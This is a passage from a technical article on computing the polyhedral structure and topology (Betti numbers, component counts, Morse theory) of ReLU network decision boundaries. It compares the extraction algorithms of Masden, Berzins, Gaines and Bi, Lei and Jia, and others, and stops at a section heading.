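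(+, 0, +, 0) · (+, 0, −, +) = (+, 0, +, +).

This is the segment from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0), which lies on the side of C away from D. A path from C to D would instead first cross the interior of the quadrilateral, where F is negative, but the rule about faces still holds.

The product also gives a test that does not use coordinates. C is a face of D, or equal to D, if and only if the product of C and D is D, which means that D has the same sign as C wherever C is not 0. The vertex (+, 0, +, 0) passes the test for the edge (+, +, +, 0). The vertex (+, 0, −, 0) fails because its product with the edge is (+, +, −, 0). Swapping the factors leaves the product unchanged if and only if both cells are faces of some common cell, where a cell counts as a face of itself.

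If every cell has a vertex, the vertices' sign sequences determine all the others. Grigsby and colleagues showed that every cell has a vertex if the network is generic and its first layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With fewer first-layer neurons, there may be no vertices. Gaines and Bi illustrate this with three inputs and two first-layer neurons. The neurons' planes meet in a line, and moving parallel to that line does not change either neuron's value or anything computed from them.

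The running example has seven vertices when the decision boundary is included.

| Vertex | x | y | 1 − x − y | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| (1, 0) | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| (0, 1) | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| (0.75, 0) | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0) | + | 0 | − | 0 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | + | − | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one of a vertex's two zeros with a plus or minus sign gives four sequences. The seven vertices therefore give 28 sequences, of which 17 are distinct, one for each edge. Replacing both zeros also gives 28 sequences, of which 11 are distinct, one for each region. Adding a point at infinity as an eighth vertex turns the plane into a sphere, and the Euler characteristic is 8 − 17 + 11 = 2, as expected for a sphere.

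The vertices also distinguish the two networks that have the same region signs. The hexagon has a vertex at (0, −4) with the signs (0, +, −, +, 0). The open curve has no vertex with these signs, although each of the four ways of replacing the zeros with + or − gives the signs of an existing region. The region signs would be enough to find every vertex if the lines were straight, but because the lines bend, a program has to start from the vertices.

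### The dual complex of cubes

Replacing + by 1 and − by −1 turns a sign sequence of length N into a point in the cube [−1, 1]^N. Sequences without zeros become corners of the cube, those with one zero become midpoints of edges, and those with two zeros become centres of square faces. Each cell of the network thus corresponds to a face of the cube whose dimension equals the cell's codimension. Masden proved that these faces form a complex made entirely of n-dimensional cubes and their faces, provided that the network is generic and supertransversal and its first layer has at least n neurons.

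This complex is dual to the network's complex because it reverses the order of inclusion. A vertex in the network's complex is a face of the edges and regions around it, but in the dual complex it corresponds to a square that contains the edges and corners corresponding to those edges and regions. The running example gives 7 squares, 17 edges and 11 corners in the four-dimensional cube. The boundary segment (+, +, +, 0) corresponds to the edge between the corners (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, +, −), which represent the regions on either side of the segment.

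Cubes are convenient for computation because they all have the same simple structure. A linear region can have any number of sides, and finding them from its inequalities takes extra work. But replacing zeros with signs in a cube's sign sequence gives the cube's faces. The dual complex therefore shows which cells are attached to which without further geometric computation.

### Finding the vertices

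Masden's algorithm adds the layers one at a time. In the first layer, setting any n neurons to zero gives n linear equations, whose solution is a vertex. The running example has three neurons and two inputs, so there are three pairs of neurons and three vertices. At each vertex, the program records 0 for the two neurons in the pair and evaluates the third to find its sign. Replacing the zeros with every combination of plus and minus signs then gives the seven regions.

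For a later layer, the program goes through the regions found so far. On each region C, the new neurons are affine functions with known coefficients. A new vertex in C or on its border solves n equations, at least one of which sets a new neuron to zero. Any others set earlier neurons to zero, and the program uses only combinations of these that define a face of C. Each solution is a candidate vertex, which lies in C or on its border if and only if the earlier neurons not used in the equations have the same signs there as on C.

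In the running example, the output is the only new neuron. On the triangle its equation is 1.5 − 2x − y = 0, and the program combines it with each of the three sides:

| Side | Solution | Remaining signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | (0, 1.5) | y is +, 1 − x − y is − | Rejected, since 1 − x − y should be + |
| y = 0 | (0.75, 0) | x is +, 1 − x − y is + | Kept |
| x + y = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | x is +, y is + | Kept |

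The seven regions have 18 sides in total, since each of the nine edges borders two regions. The program solves 18 small systems and keeps eight solutions, which are the four boundary vertices, each found from both adjacent regions. The duplicates have identical sign sequences, so a set of sequences stores each vertex only once.

The restriction to faces of C matters in deep networks because a solution could otherwise lie in an unrelated region D and still pass the test. This could happen if D has the same signs as C except at a neuron whose sign the program does not check, as with the two positive regions in the example with a = 1.5. Masden proved that it cannot happen if the equations from earlier layers define a face of C.

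Once a layer is complete, the program fills in the zeros of all the vertices found so far and moves on to the next layer. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time is polynomial in the number of hidden neurons. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* also uses signs but subdivides edges instead of regions, which makes the extraction faster.

### Why rounding does not corrupt the zeros

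Because of rounding error, a computer seldom gets exactly zero when it substitutes a computed vertex back into its equations. It might get F = 0.0000000000000002 at a vertex on the decision boundary and record a + instead of a 0. That vertex would then have only one zero, and the computed boundary would have a gap.

Masden's algorithm obtains each vertex by setting certain neurons to zero, so it records those zeros without testing for them and computes signs only for the other neurons. In a supertransversal network, the other neurons are nonzero at the vertex, so a small error normally doesn't change their signs.

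Errors can still occur if one of the other values is about as small as the rounding error. At c = 1 + ε, the running example's boundary is a tiny quadrilateral around (1, 0). One of its vertices is (1 − ε/2, 0), where the third neuron has the value ε/2. If ε is close to machine precision, the program may compute the wrong sign for this neuron and reject a real vertex. The same error can occur wherever two borders are closer together than the arithmetic can resolve.

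### From sign sequences to Betti numbers

To obtain the decision boundary, the program selects all cells whose last sign is 0. In the running example, these are the last four vertices in the table above and the four edges they generate.

| Edge | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| e1 = (+, +, +, 0) | (0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| e2 = (+, +, −, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0) |
| e3 = (+, −, −, 0) | (1.5, 0) and (1.5, −0.5) |
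| e4 = (+, −, +, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) and (0.75, 0) |

An edge's endpoints are the listed vertices obtained by changing one of its first three signs to 0. For e1 = (+, +, +, 0), changing the second sign gives the vertex (+, 0, +, 0), and changing the third gives (+, +, 0, 0). Changing the first gives (0, +, +, 0), which is not in the list.

Homology modulo 2 describes how these cells fit together without assigning them directions. *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2021) uses it for the boundaries of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are also made of flat pieces. A k-chain is a set of k-dimensional cells. Its boundary consists of the (k − 1)-dimensional cells that border an odd number of cells in the set. In a path of edges, a vertex where two edges meet cancels, so only the free ends remain. The boundary of a boundary is always empty.

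A matrix ∂k records this operation. It has a row for each (k − 1)-cell and a column for each k-cell, with a 1 where the row's cell is a facet of the column's cell and a 0 elsewhere. For the running example, ∂1 is:

| Vertex | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the four columns add up to zero, so the rank is at most 3. Among the first three columns, only e1 has a 1 in the first row, so no sum that contains e1 is zero. Columns e2 and e3 are nonzero and different, so their sum is not zero either. The first three columns are therefore independent, and the rank is exactly 3.

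If the boundary has c_k cells of dimension k, its Betti numbers are

βk = c_k − rank ∂k − rank ∂(k+1).

The first two terms give the number of independent cycles, and the last subtracts those that bound something one dimension higher. In the running example, ∂0 has rank 0 because vertices have no boundary, and ∂2 has rank 0 because there are no two-dimensional boundary cells, so β0 = 4 − 0 − 3 = 1 and β1 = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1. The decision boundary is one closed curve, and its single independent cycle is the sum of all four edges.

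With three inputs there are two boundary matrices, ∂1 and ∂2. The function |x| + |y| + |z| − 1 is zero on an octahedron, and the signs of x, y and z identify each of its cells. The 8 triangles have no zeros among these signs, the 12 edges have one and the 6 vertices have two. The ranks of ∂1 and ∂2 are 5 and 7, so the Betti numbers are β0 = 6 − 5 = 1, β1 = 12 − 5 − 7 = 0 and β2 = 8 − 7 = 1, the same as those of a sphere.

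Betti numbers calculated modulo 2 match the usual ones, defined as ranks of homology groups, when the network has two or three inputs, but they can be larger when it has four or more. For example, the boundary of a thin tube around a projective plane in four-dimensional space has β1 = 0 by the usual definition but β1 = 2 modulo 2. The number of connected components is the same either way.

### The point at infinity

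This calculation gives the wrong Betti numbers when some edges are half-lines. The open curve from the example with a = 1.5 has five vertices and six edges, two of which are half-lines with only one endpoint. The 5 by 6 matrix has rank 5, so the formula gives β0 = 0 and β1 = 1. The correct values are β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, because the curve is a single piece without loops.

Masden therefore uses the one-point compactification, which adds one point at infinity and attaches all unbounded cells to it. This adds one row to the matrix, with a 1 for every half-line. The program can recognise half-lines from the signs because only one vertex passes the face test for each. The open curve becomes a closed loop with six vertices and six edges, and the rank is still 5. The formula now gives β0 = β1 = 1, which is correct for the closed-up curve.

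A bounded boundary does not reach infinity, so the added point stays separate and increases β0 by 1. In the running example, the compactified boundary has five vertices and four edges. The new row is all zeros and the rank remains 3, so β0 = 2 and β1 = 1. The hexagon also has β0 = 2 and β1 = 1 after compactification, while the open curve has β0 = β1 = 1. The compactified Betti numbers therefore distinguish the two networks that have identical region signs.

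### Counting components and decision regions

Suppose that there are at least two inputs and the threshold is transversal. Each component of the decision boundary is then a single sheet with no loose ends or branches, and after compactification it contributes exactly one independent cycle of dimension n − 1. The total number of components is therefore β(n−1). All unbounded components meet at the point at infinity and count only once in β0, together with that point. Each bounded component adds 1 to β0. Masden concludes that

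number of bounded components = β0 − 1,

number of unbounded components = β(n−1) − β0 + 1.

The same Betti numbers also give the number of connected components of the decision regions. Alexander duality relates the holes of a shape in a sphere to those of its complement. It implies that removing a compact polyhedron X from an n-dimensional sphere leaves β(n−1)(X) + 1 connected pieces. Here the sphere is the compactified input space, and X is the decision boundary together with the point at infinity. The pieces are the components of the two decision regions, so the regions have β(n−1)(X) + 1 components in total.

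The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Alexander duality* traces such results to Jordan's theorem that a simple closed curve divides the plane into two domains. Lebesgue and Brouwer independently extended the theorem to higher dimensions in 1911. For a decision boundary at a transversal threshold, we can also understand the count by adding the boundary's components one at a time. Each new component lies in one existing piece and divides it into two, so m components leave m + 1 pieces.

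The formulas give the following results for the examples so far, including the two V-shaped curves where |x| − |y| = 1. Together, those curves have two vertices and four half-lines, and after compactification they form two loops that meet at infinity.

| Boundary | β0 | β1 | Bounded components | Unbounded components | Decision-region components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, c = 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
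| Hexagon, a = 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Open curve, a = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two V-shaped curves | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In the running example, the two decision-region components are the inside of the quadrilateral, where F is negative, and the outside, where F is positive. Of the 11 regions, the four with a negative output surround the vertex (1, 0) and join to form the inside. The other seven join along shared edges to form the outside. Alexander duality gives only the total number of components, so a program that needs a separate count for each class has to join neighbouring regions with the same output sign.

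The total also cannot be used to tell whether two particular inputs belong to the same component. This can be determined with a criterion due to Borsuk, which UC Riverside's *Alexander Duality and Borsuk's Separation Criterion* derives from the duality theorem. Two points outside a compact set A on the sphere lie in the same component if and only if A can shrink continuously to a point without passing over either of them. The quadrilateral separates (0, 0) from (1, 0), so it cannot shrink to a point without passing over one of them.

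The component formulas can fail at a non-transversal threshold, where the boundary may branch. For example, the set |x| = |y| consists of two lines that cross at the origin, so it is a single unbounded component. After compactification it has two vertices joined by four edges, which gives β0 = 1 and β1 = 3. The formula for unbounded components therefore gives 3 instead of 1. Alexander duality also holds when the boundary branches, so its count of 3 + 1 = 4 decision-region components is correct.

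With three or more inputs, boundaries with the same component counts can differ in the Betti numbers between β0 and β(n−1). *Exploiting Combinatorial Regularity for Topological and Morse Measures of ReLU Neural Networks* (Masden, 2024) shows a decision boundary that becomes a torus during training. A torus and a sphere each have one bounded component and divide space into an inside and an outside, so only β1 distinguishes them. Computing β1 requires the edges and vertices of the boundary as well as its two-dimensional faces.

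## Algorithms that find the regions and faces

Masden's algorithm starts from vertices because their signs determine every other cell. Many other programs start from the regions, which they can store as lists of inequalities, and some compute only the decision boundary. The choice affects how much work a program repeats and whether its output shows which cells touch.

### Cutting regions one neuron at a time

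Region subdivision starts with the whole input space as a single region. Each neuron in turn splits the regions that its zero set passes through. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) implemented this for fully connected ReLU networks, using only the weights and biases as input.

For each region, the program stores the inequalities that define it and a matrix for the affine map that the layers so far compute there. Each row is a formula for one neuron's value, and setting that formula equal to zero gives the hyperplane along which the neuron can cut the region. The hyperplane may miss the region, so the program checks using linear programming, a standard technique for finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities and, if required, maximizes a linear function. If the hyperplane passes through the region, the program makes two copies of the region's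 inequalities and adds "this neuron is positive" to one and "this neuron is negative" to the other. After the last cut of a layer, it picks a point inside each new region, evaluates the neurons there and sets the rows of the inactive ones to zero.

In the running example, the line x = 0 cuts the plane in two, and the line y = 0 cuts both halves. The line x + y = 1 then splits three of the four quadrants, missing the one where x and y are both negative, which brings the total to seven regions.

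Robinson and colleagues also use a tree to store the larger regions from earlier cuts. A hyperplane that misses a large region misses everything inside it, so one check can rule out a whole branch. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of regions. The number of inputs had little effect on the time per region, which suggests that the number of linear programs matters more than their size. The largest network they converted had 31,835 regions and took about a minute on a six-core desktop computer. They stopped at four inputs because the number of regions grew too quickly beyond that.

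Wang's *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* organises the same idea differently, keeping a separate list for each neuron of convex regions on which its output is affine. To process the next layer, the program intersects the previous layer's lists two at a time, discards empty intersections and removes redundant inequalities. It then forms each new neuron's weighted sum and cuts every region in which that sum changes sign. At the end, it merges neighbouring regions that share a formula. Wang ran this on thousands of random networks with seven inputs and ten hidden neurons. The merging helps to count the pieces of the function but not to find a decision boundary, because it leaves the set F = 0 unchanged and can turn convex regions into non-convex ones, which are harder to handle.

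Both programs cover the whole input space, including unbounded regions, and return a list of regions with a formula for each. One more check per region shows whether the decision boundary passes through it. The list does not show how the boundary pieces join, because it contains no vertices or shared sides. Comparing activation patterns cannot show this either, since the networks with a = 3 and a = 1.5 have the same patterns but different boundaries.

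### Splitting edges instead of regions

Region subdivision also repeats work. With D inputs, an edge of the complex has D − 1 zeros in its sign sequence and therefore borders 2^(D−1) regions. If a new neuron crosses the edge, a program that treats every region separately finds the same crossing point 2^(D−1) times. That is twice with two inputs, as in Masden's calculation for the running example, and 128 times with eight inputs.

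Arturs Berzins removed this repetition in 2023 in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*. The program stores only vertices and edges, together with their signs. It starts with the corners and edges of a bounded domain, such as a box, and carries out five steps for each neuron:

1. Evaluate the network at every vertex found so far.
2. Record the sign of the new neuron at each vertex.
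3. Select the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
4. Place a new vertex on each selected edge where the neuron is zero, and split the edge there.
5. Connect the new vertices in pairs across the two-dimensional faces that the neuron cuts.

Step 4 doesn't require solving a system of equations, because the new neuron is affine along each existing edge. If the neuron's value is p at endpoint P and −q at endpoint Q, it is zero at the point (qP + pQ)/(p + q).

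In the box where x and y both lie between −2 and 2, the running example has 13 vertices and 19 edges once the program has processed the three hidden neurons. These counts include the vertices and edges on the sides of the box. The program processes the output neuron last. Its value is −0.5 at (1, 0) and positive at the other 12 vertices, so the program selects the four edges that end at (1, 0).

| Other end of the edge | F there | New vertex |
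|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | (0.75, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1.5, 0) |
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) |

These are the four vertices of the decision boundary. The edges from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (0, 1) both border the triangle, so step 5 connects (0.75, 0) with (0.5, 0.5). The other three regions around (1, 0) each contain one of the remaining sides of the quadrilateral.

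To pair the selected edges that border the same face, the program replaces one zero at a time in each edge's sign sequence, which gives the signs of the faces next to it. This avoids comparing every selected edge with every other one, which would take too much memory in a larger network. A hyperplane that cuts a bounded convex polygon crosses exactly two of its sides, so each cut face appears twice in the resulting list, once for each edge in the pair. As in Masden's method, the signs also determine the higher-dimensional cells, so the output is enough to compute Betti numbers.

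If the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of vertices, as it did in Berzins's tests, the total running time is linear in the number of vertices, which is the slowest growth possible for a method that lists every vertex. The published program finds the pairs by sorting, which adds a logarithmic factor that hash tables would remove. On a consumer graphics card, it handled millions of cells in seconds. With two inputs, it was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, a region-subdivision program for two-dimensional inputs. Berzins attributes this to SplineCam's use of graph structures on a CPU, so the speedup reflects the hardware as well as the method. The program accepts any number of inputs, but Berzins considers it impractical above eight, even for small networks, because the complex becomes too large.

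Because the domain is bounded, every edge has exactly two ends, which keeps the data simple. However, a box in D dimensions adds 2^D corners unrelated to the network. Berzins suggests starting with a simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space), which has only D + 1 corners.

The walls can also cut the decision boundary into pieces, which is a more serious problem for topology. The hexagon from the previous section, with a = 3, has corners at (−4, 0) and (0, −4). Only two separate arcs of it lie in the box where both coordinates are between −3 and 3, so a program would report two components instead of one. A box that contains all the boundary's vertices avoids this error if every cell of the boundary has a vertex, but the locations of those vertices are not known in advance.

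### Walking from one region to the next

Subdivision has to process the last neuron before any region is final, whereas a graph search finishes one region at a time and needs no bounding box. Gaines and Bi use breadth-first search, which visits all neighbours of the starting region, then their neighbours, and so on.

The search starts from any input. The signs of the neurons at that input give one inequality per neuron for the region around it. Some inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. Each of the rest defines a facet, and changing that neuron's sign gives the region on the other side.

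A linear program can determine whether an inequality defines a facet of a region or is redundant. Suppose a neuron contributes the condition that some affine function is at most 0. The program relaxes this condition to "at most 1", keeps all the others, and maximizes the function. If the maximum is above 0, the original condition defines a facet. Otherwise, it is redundant. Relaxing the condition works better than deleting it, because without a limit the function might have no maximum.

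In the running example, the quarter-plane where x and y are negative has the conditions x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y − 1 ≤ 0. To test the last condition, the program allows x + y − 1 to rise to 1. Its maximum is still −1, at the origin, so the line x + y = 1 does not border this region. To test x ≤ 0, the program allows x to rise to 1. The point x = 1, y = 0 satisfies the other two conditions, so the maximum of x is above 0 and the line x = 0 contains a facet.

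The program records a link for every facet it finds and adds each new neighbour to a queue. When the queue is empty, the connectivity graph is complete. The search reaches every region because a path between any two regions can always cross only facets and avoid cells of dimension n − 2 or lower. If the program treats the output as another neuron, the links where the output's sign changes represent the pieces of the decision boundary.

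Each region requires one linear program per neuron. Gaines and Bi spread the work over 32 processors, and their largest networks took up to twelve hours. They completed the search for networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, but for a network with eight inputs and a single layer of 128 neurons they stopped it after eight million regions. A partial search still gives correct facts about each region it has visited, but its component count is unreliable because two pieces that look separate may join in an unvisited region.

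### Following the boundary alone

Most regions in a large network may lie far from the decision boundary. A program that computes only the boundary can follow it from one piece to the next.

Lei and Jia (2020) developed such a walk in *Analytic Marching* for computer graphics, where a network with three inputs can represent the surface of an object. They train the network so that its output approximates the signed distance to the surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. The surface is then the set F = 0, which corresponds to a decision boundary.

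The program first finds a point close to the surface by gradient descent on |F|. The signs of the neurons at this point identify a region and the plane F = 0 within it. The piece of surface in this region is a polygon, and each of its corners lies on that plane and on two of the region's bordering planes. The program therefore solves three equations for each pair of neurons and keeps the solutions that satisfy all the region's inequalities. For each neuron whose plane contains a side of the polygon, the program changes that neuron's sign to move to the neighbouring region and repeats the calculation there, until no unvisited neighbours remain.

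With 360 hidden neurons, there are 64,620 pairs of neurons to try for each polygon, although a polygon typically has fewer than ten corners. Lei, Jia and Ma (2021), in *Learning and Meshing from Deep Implicit Surface Networks*, describe a way to avoid most of this work. Starting from one known side, the program follows it to the next corner and finds the plane that cuts the side off there. That plane contains the next side, and the program continues around the polygon until it returns to its starting point. It tries nearby planes first because they are more likely to form the border.

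For networks with six hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on 1,000 objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, Lei and Jia's surfaces had an average of 146,827 faces and took 20.8 seconds to compute on an ordinary processor. They compared the results with marching cubes, the standard method, which evaluates F on a grid and places a surface between grid points where F has opposite signs. Neither marching cubes nor three similar methods reached higher accuracy, even with 512 grid points along each axis. Lei and colleagues later released AnalyticMesh, a version for graphics cards that is about ten times faster. They also extended the theory to skip connections and max-pooling.

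Lei and Jia prove that the polygons join into the complete surface if the surface is closed and no two regions have proportional formulas for F. But a walk along the surface cannot jump from one component to another, so the program needs at least one starting point on each. Lei and Jia therefore start from 100 random points. These can still miss a small component, so the number of components the program finds is only a lower bound on the true number.

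For a classifier, starting points on the boundary are easy to find. Lei and colleagues take any two inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes, so that F has opposite signs at them, and repeatedly halve the segment between them, keeping the half whose ends still differ in sign. This finds boundary components that separate known examples, but it may miss an isolated component in a part of the input space without data.

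Lei and Jia's calculation of corners works only for three inputs, but the walk itself is not limited to three. With the equation F = 0 added, Gaines and Bi's linear program tests the facets of a boundary piece instead of those of the whole region. This test works for any number of inputs and does not require the piece's vertices.

Edge subdivision can also focus on the decision boundary without missing any component inside its domain. Berzins deletes an edge as soon as its two ends have the same sign for every neuron in the remaining layers, including the output. This is safe because the neurons of the next layer are affine along the edge, so if each has the same sign at both ends, none is zero in between. The layer after that is then also affine along the edge, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. The edge therefore never splits and contains no vertex of the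 decision boundary.

Berzins tested the rule on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained to represent the outline of a rabbit.

| After | Edges without deletion | Edges with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 757 | 301 |
| Second hidden layer | 2,424 | 76 |
| Output | 2,576 | 228 |

The saving is smallest after the first layer, when many neurons remain to be processed and the ends of an edge are more likely to differ at one of them.

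### Several classes, and a count from convex hulls

Pukowski and Lu (2023), in *SkelEx and BoundEx*, handle networks with any number of classes. Their method must build the full set of regions before it can return the decision boundary. SkelEx divides a bounded box into tiles on which every class score is affine, and stores the scores at the corners of each tile. For each tile, BoundEx first assigns the whole tile to the class with the highest score at one corner. It then goes through the other classes in turn, reassigning to each the part of the tile where its score is higher than that of the currently assigned class.

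In the earlier example, the scores are 0, x and y on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The score 0 is highest at the corner (−1, −1), so BoundEx first assigns the whole square to that score's class. It then reassigns the right half to the class with score x. Next, it reassigns the part of the left half where y > 0 and the part of the right half where y > x to the class with score y. Finally, it merges neighbouring polygons of the same class, and the remaining borders form the decision boundary.

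Pukowski and Lu ran their program only on data with two inputs, because the geometry library they used does not support polygon operations in higher dimensions. They describe BoundEx as the first analytical method they know of for extracting the decision boundary of a ReLU network, but Analytic Marching had already done this for networks with three inputs and one output.

*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) counts boundary pieces from the tropical form F = f − g. Each term becomes a point, as in Brandenburg and colleagues' description, but with its constant as an extra coordinate. Each boundary piece then corresponds to an edge on the upper side of the points' convex hull that joins a point from f to a point from g. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Piwek and colleagues do not require integer weights. They counted 491 and 254 boundary pieces for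 two classifiers trained on the same two-dimensional data. The tropical form grows rapidly with depth, so the method suits only small networks.

The table below compares the methods. All of them compute the cells they find exactly, up to rounding, so the last column lists the limits on which cells each method finds.

| Method | Number of inputs | Domain | Output | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
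| Region subdivision (Robinson and colleagues) | Tested up to 4 | Unbounded | Regions and their formulas | All regions |
| Region subdivision (Wang) | Tested with 7 | Unbounded | Regions, merged if their formulas agree | All regions |
| Masden's algorithm | Any, in principle | Unbounded | Vertices with signs, and from them all cells | All cells, if each has a vertex |
| Edge subdivision (Berzins) | Up to about 8 | Bounded | Vertices and edges with signs | All cells in the domain |
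| Breadth-first search (Gaines and Bi) | Completed with 5 | Unbounded | Regions and shared facets | All regions, if the search finishes |
| Analytic Marching (Lei and Jia) | 3 | Unbounded, for closed surfaces | Faces, edges and vertices of the boundary | Only components with a starting point |
| SkelEx and BoundEx (Pukowski and Lu) | 2 | Bounded | Polygons for each class | Everything in the box |
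| Convex hulls (Piwek and colleagues) | Any, in principle | Unbounded | Number of boundary pieces | All pieces |

### Counting components without homology

A program that only counts components doesn't need the boundary matrices of the previous section. It treats each piece of the decision boundary as a node of a graph and links two pieces if they share a facet. With two inputs, the pieces are segments that share endpoints, and with three, they are polygons that share sides.

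Union-find is a standard way to count the components of a graph. Each piece starts as its own group. For each link, the program merges the groups of the two linked pieces if they differ. The groups left at the end are the components. The running time is almost proportional to the number of pieces and links.

The running example has four segments and four links. The first three links merge the four segments into one group, and the last joins two segments already in that group. The boundary therefore has one component, which matches the earlier matrix calculation.

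The same procedure can group regions instead of boundary pieces. If the links where the output changes sign are left out, it counts the components of each class separately, which Alexander duality did not do. In the running example, 13 of the 17 links remain, and they join the 11 regions into two groups, the inside and the outside of the quadrilateral. The groups also show whether two given inputs lie in the same component of a decision region. At a transversal threshold, the total number of components across both classes should be one more than the number of boundary components, so each count can be used to check the other.

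Beshkov (2025), in *A Relative Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, uses linear programs to find inputs in different regions that a network maps to the same point, and union-find to group them. The groups show where the network glues parts of the data together.

If the threshold is transversal, linking pieces that share a facet is enough to count the boundary's components, because the boundary is then a single sheet near each of its points. At other thresholds, pieces can touch without sharing a facet. For example, the function |x| + |y| − |z| is zero on two four-sided cones, one opening upward and one downward, which meet at the origin. The four pieces of each cone are linked through shared facets, but no piece of the upper cone shares a facet with a piece of the lower one, so union-find counts two components even though the set is connected. Linking pieces that share any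 vertex corrects the count.

The number of inputs determines how much a program needs beyond the component count. The cases below assume a transversal threshold and a bounded boundary.

With two inputs, every component is a closed curve with exactly one loop, so β0 and β1 both equal the number of components.

With three inputs, every component is a closed surface that encloses one cavity, so β0 and β2 both equal the number of components, c. The remaining Betti number follows from the Euler characteristic:

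β1 = 2c − (vertices − edges + faces).

The alternating sum is 2 for the octahedron, which gives β1 = 0, and 0 for a torus, which gives β1 = 2. A program such as Analytic Marching already lists the vertices, edges and faces, so it can distinguish a sphere from a torus without computing the rank of a matrix. Counting the loops of the graph would not give β1. The octahedron's graph has eight nodes and 12 links, and therefore five independent loops, but β1 is 0 because each loop bounds part of the surface.

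With four inputs, the boundary is three-dimensional and the shortcut fails, because the Euler characteristic of a closed three-dimensional shape without branches is 0 whatever its Betti numbers are. The component count still gives β0 and β3, but β1 requires the full homology computation.

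## How the boundary's topology changes with the threshold

The set F = 0 is the decision boundary at one threshold. Someone who wants fewer false alarms, or fewer missed cases, can move the threshold, and the same network then has a different boundary. In the running example, the constant c plays this role. Without it, the network is

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y) + 3 ReLU(1 − x − y),

and the boundary is the set f = c. If the graph of f is a landscape, c is a water level. The flooded part, where f ≤ c, is called the sublevel set, and the boundary is its shoreline. The shoreline moves whenever the water rises, but its topology can change only at certain levels.

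### Morse theory, smooth and piecewise linear

For smooth functions, Morse theory identifies the thresholds at which the topology changes. A critical point is where the gradient is zero. It is nondegenerate if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no zero eigenvalue. Its index is the number of negative eigenvalues, or roughly the number of independent directions in which the function falls. In the plane, a minimum has index 0, a saddle has index 1 and a maximum has index 2. The topology of the sublevel set stays the same between critical values. Passing a critical point of index k in effect attaches a k-dimensional cell: a new component for index 0, a bridge for index 1 and a patch over a hole for index 2. A Morse function has only nondegenerate critical points. *Counterexamples to Proofs for Volumetric Parameterization of Topological Sweeps* (2025) reports that almost all twice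 continuously differentiable functions are Morse functions, and that adding a small linear term is enough to turn an exception into one.

A ReLU network has no useful Hessian, because its gradient is constant on each linear region and jumps at the borders. Grunert, Kühnel and Rote (2019), in *PL Morse theory in low dimensions*, therefore define critical points by the shape of the function nearby (PL stands for piecewise linear). A point p is regular if there are piecewise linear coordinates around it in which

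F = F(p) + xₙ.

It is a nondegenerate critical point of index k if there are coordinates in which

F = F(p) − |x₁| − … − |x_k| + |x_(k+1)| + … + |xₙ|.

Any other point is degenerate, and a function without degenerate points is PL Morse. Points inside non-flat cells are regular, so only flat cells, including vertices, can be critical.

### Between flat cells nothing changes

Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no flat cell has a value between two thresholds a and b, inclusive, then the sublevel sets F ≤ a and F ≤ b have the same homotopy type, and so do the superlevel sets F ≥ a and F ≥ b. Homotopy type is coarser than homeomorphism because it also allows a shape to shrink to a lower dimension. For example, a disc has the homotopy type of a point, and a ring has that of a circle. Shapes with the same homotopy type have the same Betti numbers.

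The proof starts with a single cell on which F takes some value between a and b. F must also take values below a and above b on that cell. Otherwise its maximum or minimum there would lie within the interval, and the face where F reached it would be a flat cell with a forbidden value. The slice F = t of the cell therefore keeps the same arrangement of faces as t moves from a to b, and slices in neighbouring cells stay attached. Grigsby and colleagues handle unbounded cells by shrinking them onto bounded ones along directions in which F is constant. The decision boundaries at a and b therefore have the same Betti numbers.

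Since a network has finitely many flat cells, its sublevel sets have only finitely many homotopy types. A program can find them all by testing each value that F takes on a flat cell and one threshold in each gap between these values. In the running example, the flat cells are the three corners of the triangle, with values 1, 2 and 3. The sweep looks like this:

| c | Boundary | Edges |
|---|---|---|
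| Below 1 | Empty | 0 |
| 1 | The point (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1.5 | Quadrilateral around (1, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | Quadrilateral through (0, 1) | 4 |
| 2.5 | Hexagon around (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6 |
| 3 | Pentagon through (0, 0) | 5 |
| 4 | Hexagon around the whole triangle | 6 |

The hexagon at c = 2.5 has corners (0.25, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 1.25), (0, 1.25), (2.5, 0) and (2.5, −1.5). It has two more edges than the quadrilateral at c = 1.5 because the boundary has moved past (0, 1) into two more regions. Both polygons are single closed curves, so their Betti numbers are the same. The boundary's faces changed at c = 2, but its topology did not. This does not follow from the theorem, which applies only to intervals that do not contain the value of a flat cell.

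### The test at a vertex

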